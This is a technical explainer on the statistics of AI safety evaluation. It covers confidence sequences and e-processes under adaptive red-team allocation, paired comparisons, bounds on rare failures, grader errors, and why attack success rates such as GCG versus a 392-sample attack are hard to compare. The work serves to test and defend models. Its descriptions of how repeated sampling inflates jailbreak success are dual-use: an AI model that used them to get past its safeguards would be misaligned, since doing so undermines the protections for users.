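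$$1\;\ge\;E[M_\tau(m)]\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\,P\big(M_t(m)\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\le n\big).$$

The probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, however long the evaluation runs. With $\alpha=5\%$, the evaluator rejects $m$ once the capital reaches 20. The values of $m$ she has not rejected form a 95% confidence sequence, because it misses the true rate only if the capital against that rate ever reaches 20.

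None of this depends on how often the sampling rule tests the arm. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*. In a run that tests another arm, the factor for arm $k$ is 1. In a run that tests arm $k$, its average is at most 1, whatever led the rule to choose that arm. The average over both cases is therefore at most 1, so the expected capital still does not increase from one run to the next.

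The proof never divides by a propensity, so the method works with an ordinary UCB rule. It also works when a person chooses among fixed prompts by intuition and keeps no record of why. If she instead writes new attacks and assigns them to an arm as she goes, the proof no longer applies, because the arm's failure rate may change with what she has seen.

A simple choice of prediction shows how wide the intervals are. After $F_k$ failures in $n_k$ runs, let $\lambda=(F_k+1)/(n_k+2)$, which is the mean of the Beta distribution that Thompson sampling uses. The factors then multiply out to

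$$M_t(m)=\frac{1}{(n_k+1)\,\binom{n_k}{F_k}m^{F_k}(1-m)^{n_k-F_k}}.$$

After 150 failures in 500 runs, the 95% confidence sequence goes from 23.3% to 37.4%. The ordinary interval for a fixed budget is a little over half as wide, from 26.0% to 34.0%. After 500 runs without a failure, the confidence sequence excludes rates above 1.8%, while an exact two-sided interval for a fixed budget excludes rates above 0.7%.

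### What it costs to compare two arms

The easiest way to get a confidence sequence for the gap is to compute a 97.5% sequence for each arm and subtract. With probability at least 95%, both sequences contain their arms' true failure rates at all times, so the gap lies between A's lower limit minus B's upper limit and A's upper limit minus B's lower limit. With 150 failures in 500 runs on each arm, this gives ±14.9 points, compared with ±5.7 for the t-test.

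Combining the evidence first is more efficient. To test whether both arms have the same rate $p$, the evaluator multiplies the two capitals, $M_A(p)\,M_B(p)$. Each run changes only one of them, so the product is again a fair game if $p$ is the common rate. Since she does not know $p$, she declares a gap only if the product reaches 20 for every possible value of $p$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the evidence from the two arms. Kaufmann and Koolen add up evidence this way in their work on bandits, which *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) takes as a starting point. To get an interval for the gap, she tests each possible gap $\delta$ in the same way, using $M_A(p+\delta)\,M_B(p)$.

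With 500 runs per arm and rates near 30%, the observed rates must differ by about 12.3 points for this test to detect a gap, compared with 5.7 points for a fixed-budget interval. With a 941/59 split, the thresholds are roughly 25 and 12 points. The confidence sequence is therefore about twice as wide as the fixed-budget interval in both cases, and it does not recover the precision lost to the uneven split.

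If the true gap is 10 points, about 22% of evaluations with an even split would show a large enough difference at the 1,000th run, and a few more would have done so earlier. By comparison, the planned t-test has 93% power. The sequence is useful when the gap is larger than expected. If one variant fails on 40% of runs and the other on 20%, an evaluator who alternates between them will typically see a large enough difference after about 330 runs and can save the remaining runs.

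### Estimating one average over a prompt pool

To estimate the average failure rate of a prompt pool, the evaluator chooses which prompts to score so that the interval for a single number shrinks quickly. *CELEUS* (2026) does this with cheap predictions. Before testing starts, a *surrogate*, for instance a smaller model, supplies a predicted score $s_j$ for each of the $N$ prompts. In round $t$, the method picks one of the prompts not yet scored, prompt $j$ with probability $q_t(j)$, and observes its true score $Y_j$. If it picks prompt $i$, the round produces the signal

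$$S_t=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{scored}}Y_j+\sum_{\text{not yet scored}}s_j\right)+\frac{Y_i-s_i}{N\,q_t(i)}.$$

The first part fills in the missing scores with predictions, and the second corrects for prediction errors by inverse-propensity weighting. As in augmented IPW, the selection probability cancels on average, so the expected correction is the total error of the remaining predictions, divided by $N$. The signal's expected value is therefore the pool's true mean in every round, even if the surrogate is poor and the selection probabilities depend on everything seen so far. *CELEUS* tests each possible value of the pool average by betting on these signals, and stops when the interval of values not yet rejected is narrow enough.

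The experiments used a sentiment benchmark (SST-2), a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and a news classification task (AG News), with pools of 68,000 to 128,000 items and a target width of five percentage points. The baseline was a standard e-process with uniform sampling.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling, standard e-process | New signal, uniform sampling, no surrogate | Full method | Saving of the full method |
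|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The saving of 54% to 62% comes from several changes, only one of which is the adaptive choice of prompts. The method in the middle column samples uniformly and makes no predictions, yet it already saves 37% to 46%. Measured separately, uncertainty-guided selection reduced the variance of a single signal by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and 5% on AG News.

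The one test on safety data gave a smaller saving. It used a pool of 99,442 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scored Qwen2.5-72B's replies. The full method needed a median of 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the baseline's 745.5. The researchers had chosen one setting after trying five values on the same pool, so this figure may somewhat overstate the saving.

On the three benchmarks, the method also reduces only the number of answers that need checking, not the number of model runs, because the selection rule uses the tested model's own outputs on the whole pool. This is worthwhile if people grade the answers, but it would save nothing for a red team that spends most of its budget querying the model. The toxicity test chooses prompts using only the surrogate's scores, so the tested model doesn't have to answer the whole pool.

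The guarantee covers the average score in the pool, with one fixed score per prompt. A claim about all prompts of a similar kind requires the pool to be a random sample of them, and an additional margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

on each side, where $\alpha_2$ is the part of the error rate reserved for this step. At the paper's value of 2.5%, the margin is 0.6 points for the SST-2 pool but 6.6 points for a pool of 500 prompts. Scoring more prompts from the same pool doesn't reduce it. A total width of five points is out of reach for any pool with fewer than about 3,500 prompts.

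*CELEUS* was motivated partly by a flaw in Cer-Eval, a 2025 method by Ganghua Wang and colleagues that also stops when an interval is narrow enough. Cer-Eval divides the pool into groups of similar items and samples from each. Its proof assumes that the groups are fixed, but the practical algorithm keeps redrawing them using the observed scores, then computes the interval from the same scores. The published guarantee therefore does not extend to the practical algorithm. In a synthetic test of this weakness, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of trials, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods. This result does not establish that adaptive grouping must fail, and *CELEUS* does not claim that it does.

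### Why uneven querying can slow the intervals

In a preliminary paper, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) study nearly the same problem and are less optimistic about adaptive selection. They use the records of earlier models to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, and design a rule that picks the questions expected to shrink the interval fastest. In synthetic tests with 500 questions, uniform sampling sometimes did better. For intervals based on betting, uniform sampling clearly beat the rule even when the rule knew the true probability of a correct answer to every question.

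The reason lies in how much the gambler can stake. Hsu and Shekhar multiply her capital by $1+\lambda(S_t-m)$ in each round, where $\lambda$ is now the size of the bet and $S_t$ a signal much like the one above. The capital must never become negative, so $\lambda$ has to be small enough for the worst signal that could occur. That would come from the least likely question, whose error is divided by the smallest probability, $h$. The largest bet that the true value is above $m$ is therefore

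$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{1}{m+\dfrac{1}{Nh}}.$$

Under uniform sampling, $h=1/N$ and the largest bet against $m=0.3$ is 0.77. The largest bet falls to 0.10 if the least likely question has a tenth of the uniform probability, and to 0.05 if it has a twentieth, which is the minimum their adaptive rule allows in the tests with predicted probabilities. This limit applies in every round, even though the rule almost never picks the question that causes it. Small bets make the capital grow slowly, so wrong values of $m$ take longer to reject.

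Hsu and Shekhar also test an e-process based on likelihood ratios, which does not need to shrink its bets in this way but is more sensitive to wrong predictions. Here too, no querying rule was best in all five synthetic settings, though betting with uniform sampling was competitive in every one. The simulations compute the intervals on a grid of candidate values, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say does not in general produce a valid confidence sequence, so the results are better evidence about speed than about coverage.

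The two papers are compatible given how uneven their sampling rules are. *CELEUS* keeps each prompt's probability at or above 40% of the uniform value, and in its tests the intervals narrowed more slowly with lower limits. In the toxicity test, the best of the five limits was 80%, which is close to uniform sampling. Most of the benefit seems to come from good predictions and a mild preference for uncertain prompts. A red-teaming rule that concentrates on the prompts most likely to fail is far more uneven and would estimate a pool average poorly.

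### Does any attack family fail too often?

In 2026, several researchers published tests of whether any arm's failure rate exceeds a limit $u$. The null hypothesis is that every arm's failure rate is at or below $u$.

Sandoval and colleagues show that a gambler can bet with a single capital across all arms. If every arm satisfies the null hypothesis, each run is a fair or losing bet whichever arm she picks, so the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. If the null hypothesis is that each arm fails on at most 5% of runs, and she always predicts a failure rate of 15%, a failure multiplies her capital by 3 and a run without one multiplies it by about 0.89. On an arm that truly fails on 15% of runs, she will typically need about 43 runs to reach the threshold, though three failures in the first three runs would be enough, since $3^3=27$. Their full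 algorithm learns both which arm to test and how to bet on it, and in the long run its evidence grows as fast as it would if it had made the best choices from the start.

Reaching 20 shows that some arm exceeds the limit, but not which one. To identify it, Lin and colleagues keep a separate capital for each of the $K$ arms. They find the largest $r$ for which the $r$ largest capitals have all reached $K/(\alpha r)$, and declare those $r$ arms to be over the limit. With 30 attack families and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single family would need a capital of 600, and three together would need 200 each. On average, at most 5% of the declared arms are false discoveries, at any stopping time. If the rule also stops testing arms it has already declared, later data can never reverse a declaration, and the remaining runs go to the undecided arms.

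Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Experiments*, use large-sample approximations instead. Their pooled test adds up all runs, each measured against the limit in units of its own arm's estimated standard deviation:

$$H=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Y_t-u}{\hat\sigma_{A_t}}.$$

Like square-root weighting, this gives every run about the same variance, whichever arms the rule selects. If every arm's failure rate is exactly at the limit, $H$ is approximately standard normal, and rates below the limit only lower it. This test is valid under any adaptive allocation, but not with early stopping. A second test allows early stopping because it compares each sufficiently sampled arm's t-statistic with a boundary that holds at all times. It also identifies which arm exceeds the limit.

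In simulations with 5 to 50 arms, 200 to 2,000 runs and an ordinary UCB rule, the pooled test had a false-positive rate between 2.5% and 6.4% at a nominal 5% level. The second test had a rate of up to 9.3% with one boundary and up to 6.0% with another. The exact e-processes are safer for rare failures because they need no normal approximation.

These tests have the most power when runs go to the arm whose mean exceeds the limit by the most standard deviations. In a simulation where the arm with the highest mean was also the noisiest, a rule that targeted this ratio reached about 75% power, compared with 44% for ordinary UCB and 26% for an even split. With 0/1 scores and the same limit $u$ for all arms, the ratio is $(p-u)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which always rises with the failure rate $p$. A red-teaming rule that targets the highest failure rate therefore also targets the arm with the highest ratio.

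A developer may instead want to show that every attack family is below the limit. The evaluator then has to reject, for each family separately, the hypothesis that its rate is 5% or more. Failing to find a family above the limit is not enough, because the search may have tested such a family too little. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of families, since the overall claim is false only if at least one of these rejections is wrong, but every family needs its own runs. A gambler who predicts a failure rate of 1% multiplies her capital by 1.042 for each run without a failure and reaches 20 after 73 of them. One failure cuts the capital by four fifths and adds about 40 runs. Thirty families therefore need at least 2,190 runs, even if the model never fails, and an adaptive rule cannot reduce that number by skipping families that look harmless.

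## How safety evaluation differs from clinical trials and online experiments

Most of the methods described so far come from clinical trials and online experiments. Unlike a doctor or a website owner, an evaluator of AI models can repeat a test on the same prompt and control every step in software. She also has new problems, because failures may be extremely rare, attacks improve during the test, and the scoring program makes mistakes.

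### How adaptive trials and online experiments work

In a trial with *response-adaptive randomization*, each new patient has a higher chance of receiving the treatment that has done better so far. The main reason is ethical, since fewer patients get the worse treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says patients may also be more willing to enrol in such a trial, according to ACRP's *FDA Offers Guidance on Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019).

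A well-known example is a trial that Robert Bartlett and colleagues published in 1985 of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, in newborns with respiratory failure. Each infant's treatment was drawn from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. A survival added a ball for the treatment the infant had received, and a death added one for the other treatment. The eleven infants who received ECMO all survived, and the one who received conventional care died.

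This evidence is weak because the comparison has only one control patient. If the treatments were equally good, re-drawing the treatment assignments from the urn, with the twelve outcomes in their original order, would still give ECMO all eleven survivors 5.1% of the time. A British trial with 185 infants and an even split between treatments confirmed the benefit in 1996.

Online experiments work in much the same way. A website shows visitors different versions of a page, counts clicks or purchases, and sends more visitors to the version that does better. The motive is usually commercial, because each visitor who sees the worse version may be a lost sale. Results arrive within minutes, and the software can record the propensity for each visitor.

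The latest regulatory text is FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a non-binding draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025. At its June 2026 assembly, ICH finalized a different guideline, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, so E20 was apparently still a draft then.

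Under the draft, a company has to plan every possible adaptation before the trial starts, control the false-positive rate, and estimate the treatment effect with little or no bias. It should also hide interim results from the people running the trial. If simulations are needed to establish the false-positive rate, FDA suggests at least 100,000 repetitions per scenario. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry groups objected that companies would have to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

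FDA's main concern with response-adaptive randomization is trends over time. If early patients are sicker and more likely to be in the control group, the new treatment will look better than it is. One accepted solution is to change the allocation only once or a few times and combine the stages with weights fixed in advance, much as the batched test does.

### Giving both variants the same prompts

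A clinical trial usually can't give one patient both treatments from the same starting point, but an evaluator can send the same prompt to both variants in fresh conversations. This prevents one variant from getting harder prompts by chance.

Suppose a quarter of the prompts fail on 90% of runs under either variant and the rest fail on 10%, for an average of 30%. If $p_j$ is the failure rate on prompt $j$ and $\bar p$ the average, the difference between two runs on the same random prompt has variance

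$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)-2\operatorname{Var}(p_j)=0.42-0.24=0.18.$$

With 500 runs per variant, testing both variants on the same prompts, rather than on separate random ones, reduces the standard error of the difference in failure rates from 2.9 percentage points to 1.9. Separate prompts would need 2.3 times as many runs for the same precision.

The analysis has to use the pairing as well. Suppose both variants fail on 100 of the 500 prompts, only A fails on 60, only B fails on 35, and neither fails on the other 305. The observed rates are 32% and 27%, and an ordinary t-test gives 1.74, which is not significant. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired 0/1 outcomes, uses only the prompts where the results differ:

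$$\frac{60-35}{\sqrt{60+35}}=2.56.$$

Pairing also allows a sampling rule to search for prompts that cause failures without making the test invalid. The software can give the rule the number of variants that failed on each prompt, but not which one failed. If the variants have equal failure rates on every prompt, each of the 95 prompts on which only one variant failed is equally likely to be a failure by A or by B, and the rule's choices don't depend on which it was. The number of failures by A alone then follows a binomial distribution with 95 trials and probability one half, however the rule selects prompts. The exact p-value is about 0.014.

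This test supports a narrower conclusion than a comparison over a whole prompt pool. If A is weak on some topics and B on others, their average failure rates over the pool may be equal even though the search concentrates on A's weak topics. The test can then correctly show that A fails more often on the chosen prompts, but this does not imply a gap over the whole pool.

### Controlling the sampling rule

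The evaluator also writes the sampling rule, and a script can follow it exactly, so the evaluator can simulate the rule to find the right cutoff. The FDA discourages deterministic allocation in trials partly because people may predict the next assignment. A doctor who did so could delay enrolling a very sick patient. Nobody can time cases this way when prompts come from a fixed list, so a deterministic UCB rule is less of a problem in safety evaluation.

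If the test runs in a closed environment, a failure harms nobody, so the ethical reason for an uneven split also no longer applies. An evaluator can use part of the budget for an adaptive search for failures and the rest for an evenly split comparison with fresh runs. Doing the same in a trial would mean knowingly giving half of the later patients a treatment that looks worse.

These advantages depend on the model staying the same. If a company updates a hosted model during the test, or if a server problem affects several runs at once, repeated runs no longer test one fixed system.

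### Failures that occur once in a thousand runs

Suppose two variants both fail on one run in 1,000 and each gets 1,000 runs. A variant has a 37% chance of showing no failures ($0.999^{1000}$), and in 14% of evaluations neither variant fails, so the t-statistic is undefined. The normal approximation is poor even if the evaluator fixes the split in advance:

| Fixed split | False positives at the usual cutoff of 1.96 |
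|---|---|
| 1,000 runs on each variant | 1.4% |
| 1,900 runs on A, 100 on B | 11% |

In the second row, B has a 90% chance of showing no failures. If it shows none, its estimated variance is zero, as if the evaluator knew that B never fails. The t-statistic is then approximately the square root of the number of failures on A, so four failures on A are enough to declare A worse.

An adaptive rule that produces such lopsided splits has the same problem. Thompson sampling has a second one, because its usual starting distribution still affects the allocation when failures are this rare. The exact shuffling test controls false positives, but it cannot make up for too little data. Detecting the difference between one failure in 1,000 runs and one in 2,000 with 80% power takes about 47,000 runs per variant.

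If a variant shows no failures, the evaluator can still report an upper bound on its rate. The bound is the rate at which $n$ clean runs would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, three times the true rate in the example. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a model that fails once in 2,000 runs on average has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

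The bound remains valid under adaptive allocation and stopping, provided that the arm's true failure rate stays constant. Let $N$ be the number of clean runs at which the bound first falls below the true rate $p$. The evaluator can report a bound that is too low only if the first $N$ runs on the arm are all clean, which has a probability of at most 5% under any allocation or stopping rule. After 500 clean runs, the confidence sequence described earlier gives a higher limit of 1.8%, compared with 0.6% here, because it also covers arms with failures.

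### How much a clean test is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result should change one's belief that a model is safe. Kaur compares a higher failure rate $p$ with a lower rate $rp$, where $r=0.5$ means that the model fails half as often. The likelihood ratio for $n$ clean runs is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

One multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by this number. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, so a clean result moves even odds only to about 44:56. To multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, the test needs about

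$$n\ge\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

clean runs. Kaur gives these requirements for $r=0.5$:

| Requirement | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model at rate $p$ shows no failures | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The formula also gives the lowest failure rate that a given budget can test. With at most 100,000 independent runs, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Below that rate, a larger benchmark helps little, and the developer needs other evidence.

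Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The two are equally strong at a rate of about

$$p^\times=\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and $r=0.5$. Above this rate, the clean result carries more evidence. But above about twice this rate, a single failure also counts in the model's favour. At $p=1\%$, one would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so one failure suggests the lower rate too.

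The audit applies these calculations to eight published test suites. At a failure rate of 1%, the power to detect a 50% reduction ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. The power is 22.6% for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Seven of the eight suites still have at least the 299 prompts needed to make zero failures unlikely for a model that fails 1% of the time. None is large enough to do so for a model that fails 0.1% of the time, which would complete AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time.

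The audit assumes the failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite, so it reflects the suites' size, not their quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both limits.

For adaptive attacks, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chance that the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, $q_1$, and against an acceptable one, $q_0$. If $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With the same $q_1$ but $q_0=0.85$, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. A method that breaks almost every model therefore provides little evidence about which ones are safe. Measuring $q_1$ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous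 ability.

In this analysis, a campaign of 100 messages counts as one trial if an expert adjusts each message to the last reply. The methods in earlier sections count every run as a separate trial, but they assume that each arm has a constant failure rate. An expert who writes new attacks during the campaign breaks that assumption, and only a new campaign repeats the same procedure.

### Attacks that improve during the test

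An automated attack generator that learns from successful attempts also breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate. If its attacks improve equally against both variants, the batched test and a paired test remain valid.

Changes that affect only one variant are harder to handle. Suppose half of a pool's prompts make A fail on 60% of runs and never affect B, while the other half do the reverse. Both variants fail on 30% of runs on average. A generator that trains on A's replies will learn to produce the first kind of prompt. If the evaluator then freezes its attacks and sends them to both variants, A fails on 60% of runs and B on none. This result is accurate for those attacks but does not show which variant is safer overall.

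In a fairer design, the evaluator gives the generator the same budget against each variant, combines the two sets of attacks and tests both variants on all of them. She should use fresh runs for the final test. If she reuses the runs that led the generator to select a prompt, the variant it was attacking starts with a recorded failure on that prompt.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a constant failure rate by predicting how many replies a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one. It calculates a lower bound on this number that should hold for, say, 90% of new prompts. The replies to one prompt may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be a random sample.

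Their guarantee also requires that the maximum number of replies for a prompt not depend on the replies already seen. An evaluator can set a higher limit for a prompt that looks risky, but cannot raise the limit in response to a nearly unsafe early reply. The method therefore works for attacks that change over time, but not for the adaptive allocation that most red-teaming tools use.

Human attackers also learn. In a trial, the randomization software records every assignment probability, but a human red team has such a record only if it uses the blinded coin flips described earlier.

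### Graders that make different errors on different variants

Trials have measurement errors too, but a death or a survival leaves less room for interpretation than a long answer from a language model. Most automated evaluations rely on another model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how grading errors can create a gap between equally safe systems. If a system's true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

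$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader detects and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as failures.

A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still make the comparison between them unfair. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it gives them average scores of 60% and 46%. The grader's true positive rate is 90% on the first system and 76% on the second, and its false positive rate is 30% on the first and 16% on the second.

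When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures and create a difference between variants that doesn't exist. Suppose two variants each fail on 0.1% of runs and the grader detects every failure, but wrongly flags 1% of A's safe answers and 2% of B's. The observed failure rates will be about 1.1% and 2.1%. More runs make the error more likely, since an ordinary t-test will wrongly find a difference about 70% of the time with 2,000 runs per variant and almost always with 10,000.

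In practice, the choice of grader can reverse which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, with a rule-based grader, had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Adaptive allocation can make such errors worse because the sampling rule relies on the grader's labels, not the true outcomes. If ten attack families each succeed on 1% of runs, but one produces garbled replies that the grader wrongly flags 20% of the time, the rule will send most runs to that family and the search will find weaknesses in the grader instead of the model.

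If people check a random sample of answers from each variant, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In the first example, this returns 50% for both systems. The correction adds uncertainty, especially for rare failures, because a small error in the FPR can be larger than $\alpha$.

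### Many runs on a few prompts

Repeating a prompt helps compare variants, but it does not increase the number of prompts sampled. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 random prompts 20 times each, for a total of 1,000 runs. As before, a quarter of the prompts fail 90% of the time and the rest fail 10% of the time. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the average failure rate. If the result is meant to apply to similar prompts in general, the correct standard error is 5.0 points, because the 50 prompts may by chance include too many that fail often.

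The usual correction divides the number of runs by the *design effect*,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ measures how similar runs on the same prompt are. Here $\rho$ is 0.57 and the design effect is about 12, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 84 independent ones. A milder form of clustering arises when a test suite contains many paraphrases of the same request. Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 and $\rho=0.1$, a suite keeps only about 29% of its apparent size.

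The standard error depends on the question. For the average failure rate over these 50 prompts, it is 0.9 points. For the gap between two variants that both receive all 50 prompts 20 times each, it is 1.3 points if each prompt is equally hard for both. If each variant received a separate set of 50 prompts, it would be 7.1 points. An adaptive rule that keeps returning to prompts that have already produced failures tests fewer different prompts, so its results are less informative about prompts outside the test.

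Reports often do not specify the unit they count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate how often a single answer is harmful.

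### Success rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have a problem that no significance test can solve. They say a comparison is meaningful when the true quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the observed rates measure those quantities properly (*measurement validity*).

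To meet the first condition, an evaluator has to state what counts as a harmful answer, which distribution of harmful requests the test represents, what the attacker knows and can do, and how she combines the results of several attempts on one request. A medical journal would reject a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but similar comparisons are common in red-teaming.

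In 2023, for example, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a rival called GCG. Their attack sampled 392 answers to each request under different generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. GCG adjusted its prompt over 500 steps but then generated only one answer.

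With enough attempts, even a weak attack looks strong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

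A significance test would not have revealed the problem with comparing the 89% and 31%. With 100 requests per attack, the difference would be about ten standard errors, and it would be correct to conclude that the underlying probabilities differ. The problem is that they differ at least partly because one attack got many more chances to produce a harmful answer.

Adaptive allocation can cause the same mismatch within one evaluation. Suppose two variants both fail on 5% of attempts, but the sampling rule leads to 20 attempts per request against A and five against B. At least one attempt will produce a failure for 64% of requests against A and 23% against B. A t-test corrected for adaptive sampling would rightly show no difference in the failure rate per attempt, but the correction would not make these two percentages comparable.

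The second condition can fail because of the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of company policies. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable. A high success rate on this set shows mainly that the model answers acceptable or borderline questions.

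Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of harmful behaviour, because a single confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, whatever the success rate. Kaur accepts the criticism but rejects the further conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since a well-defined and large enough test can still bound a failure rate.

### The average case and the worst case

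Two variants with the same average failure rate can pose different risks. Suppose variant A fails on 0.1% of runs for every prompt, while variant B always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. Running many random prompts once each cannot distinguish them, and a test for a difference in average failure rate should not find one, because the averages are equal. But an attacker who finds one of B's bad prompts can reuse it to make B fail every time.

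Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompt among many from a much smaller sample. For each prompt they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that it follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c},$$

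and they fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. If, for example, $Q(100)$ is 0.0001% and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.01%, then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third when $n$ grows tenfold. Two more steps of the same size give a forecast of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, even though every prompt in the sample might have looked safe in ordinary testing.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could read directly from the model. Estimating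 the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per prompt.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between a cheap prompt-writing model and a better, more expensive one. In 63% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the higher elicitation probability, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

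The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt. The ten worst prompts from an adaptive search also cannot replace the ten worst from a random sample, because the search selects for bad prompts and nobody knows how many ordinary prompts each one represents. An evaluator can still adapt how often she tests each prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest starting with a random set and stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst, which saves runs without changing which prompts are in the sample.
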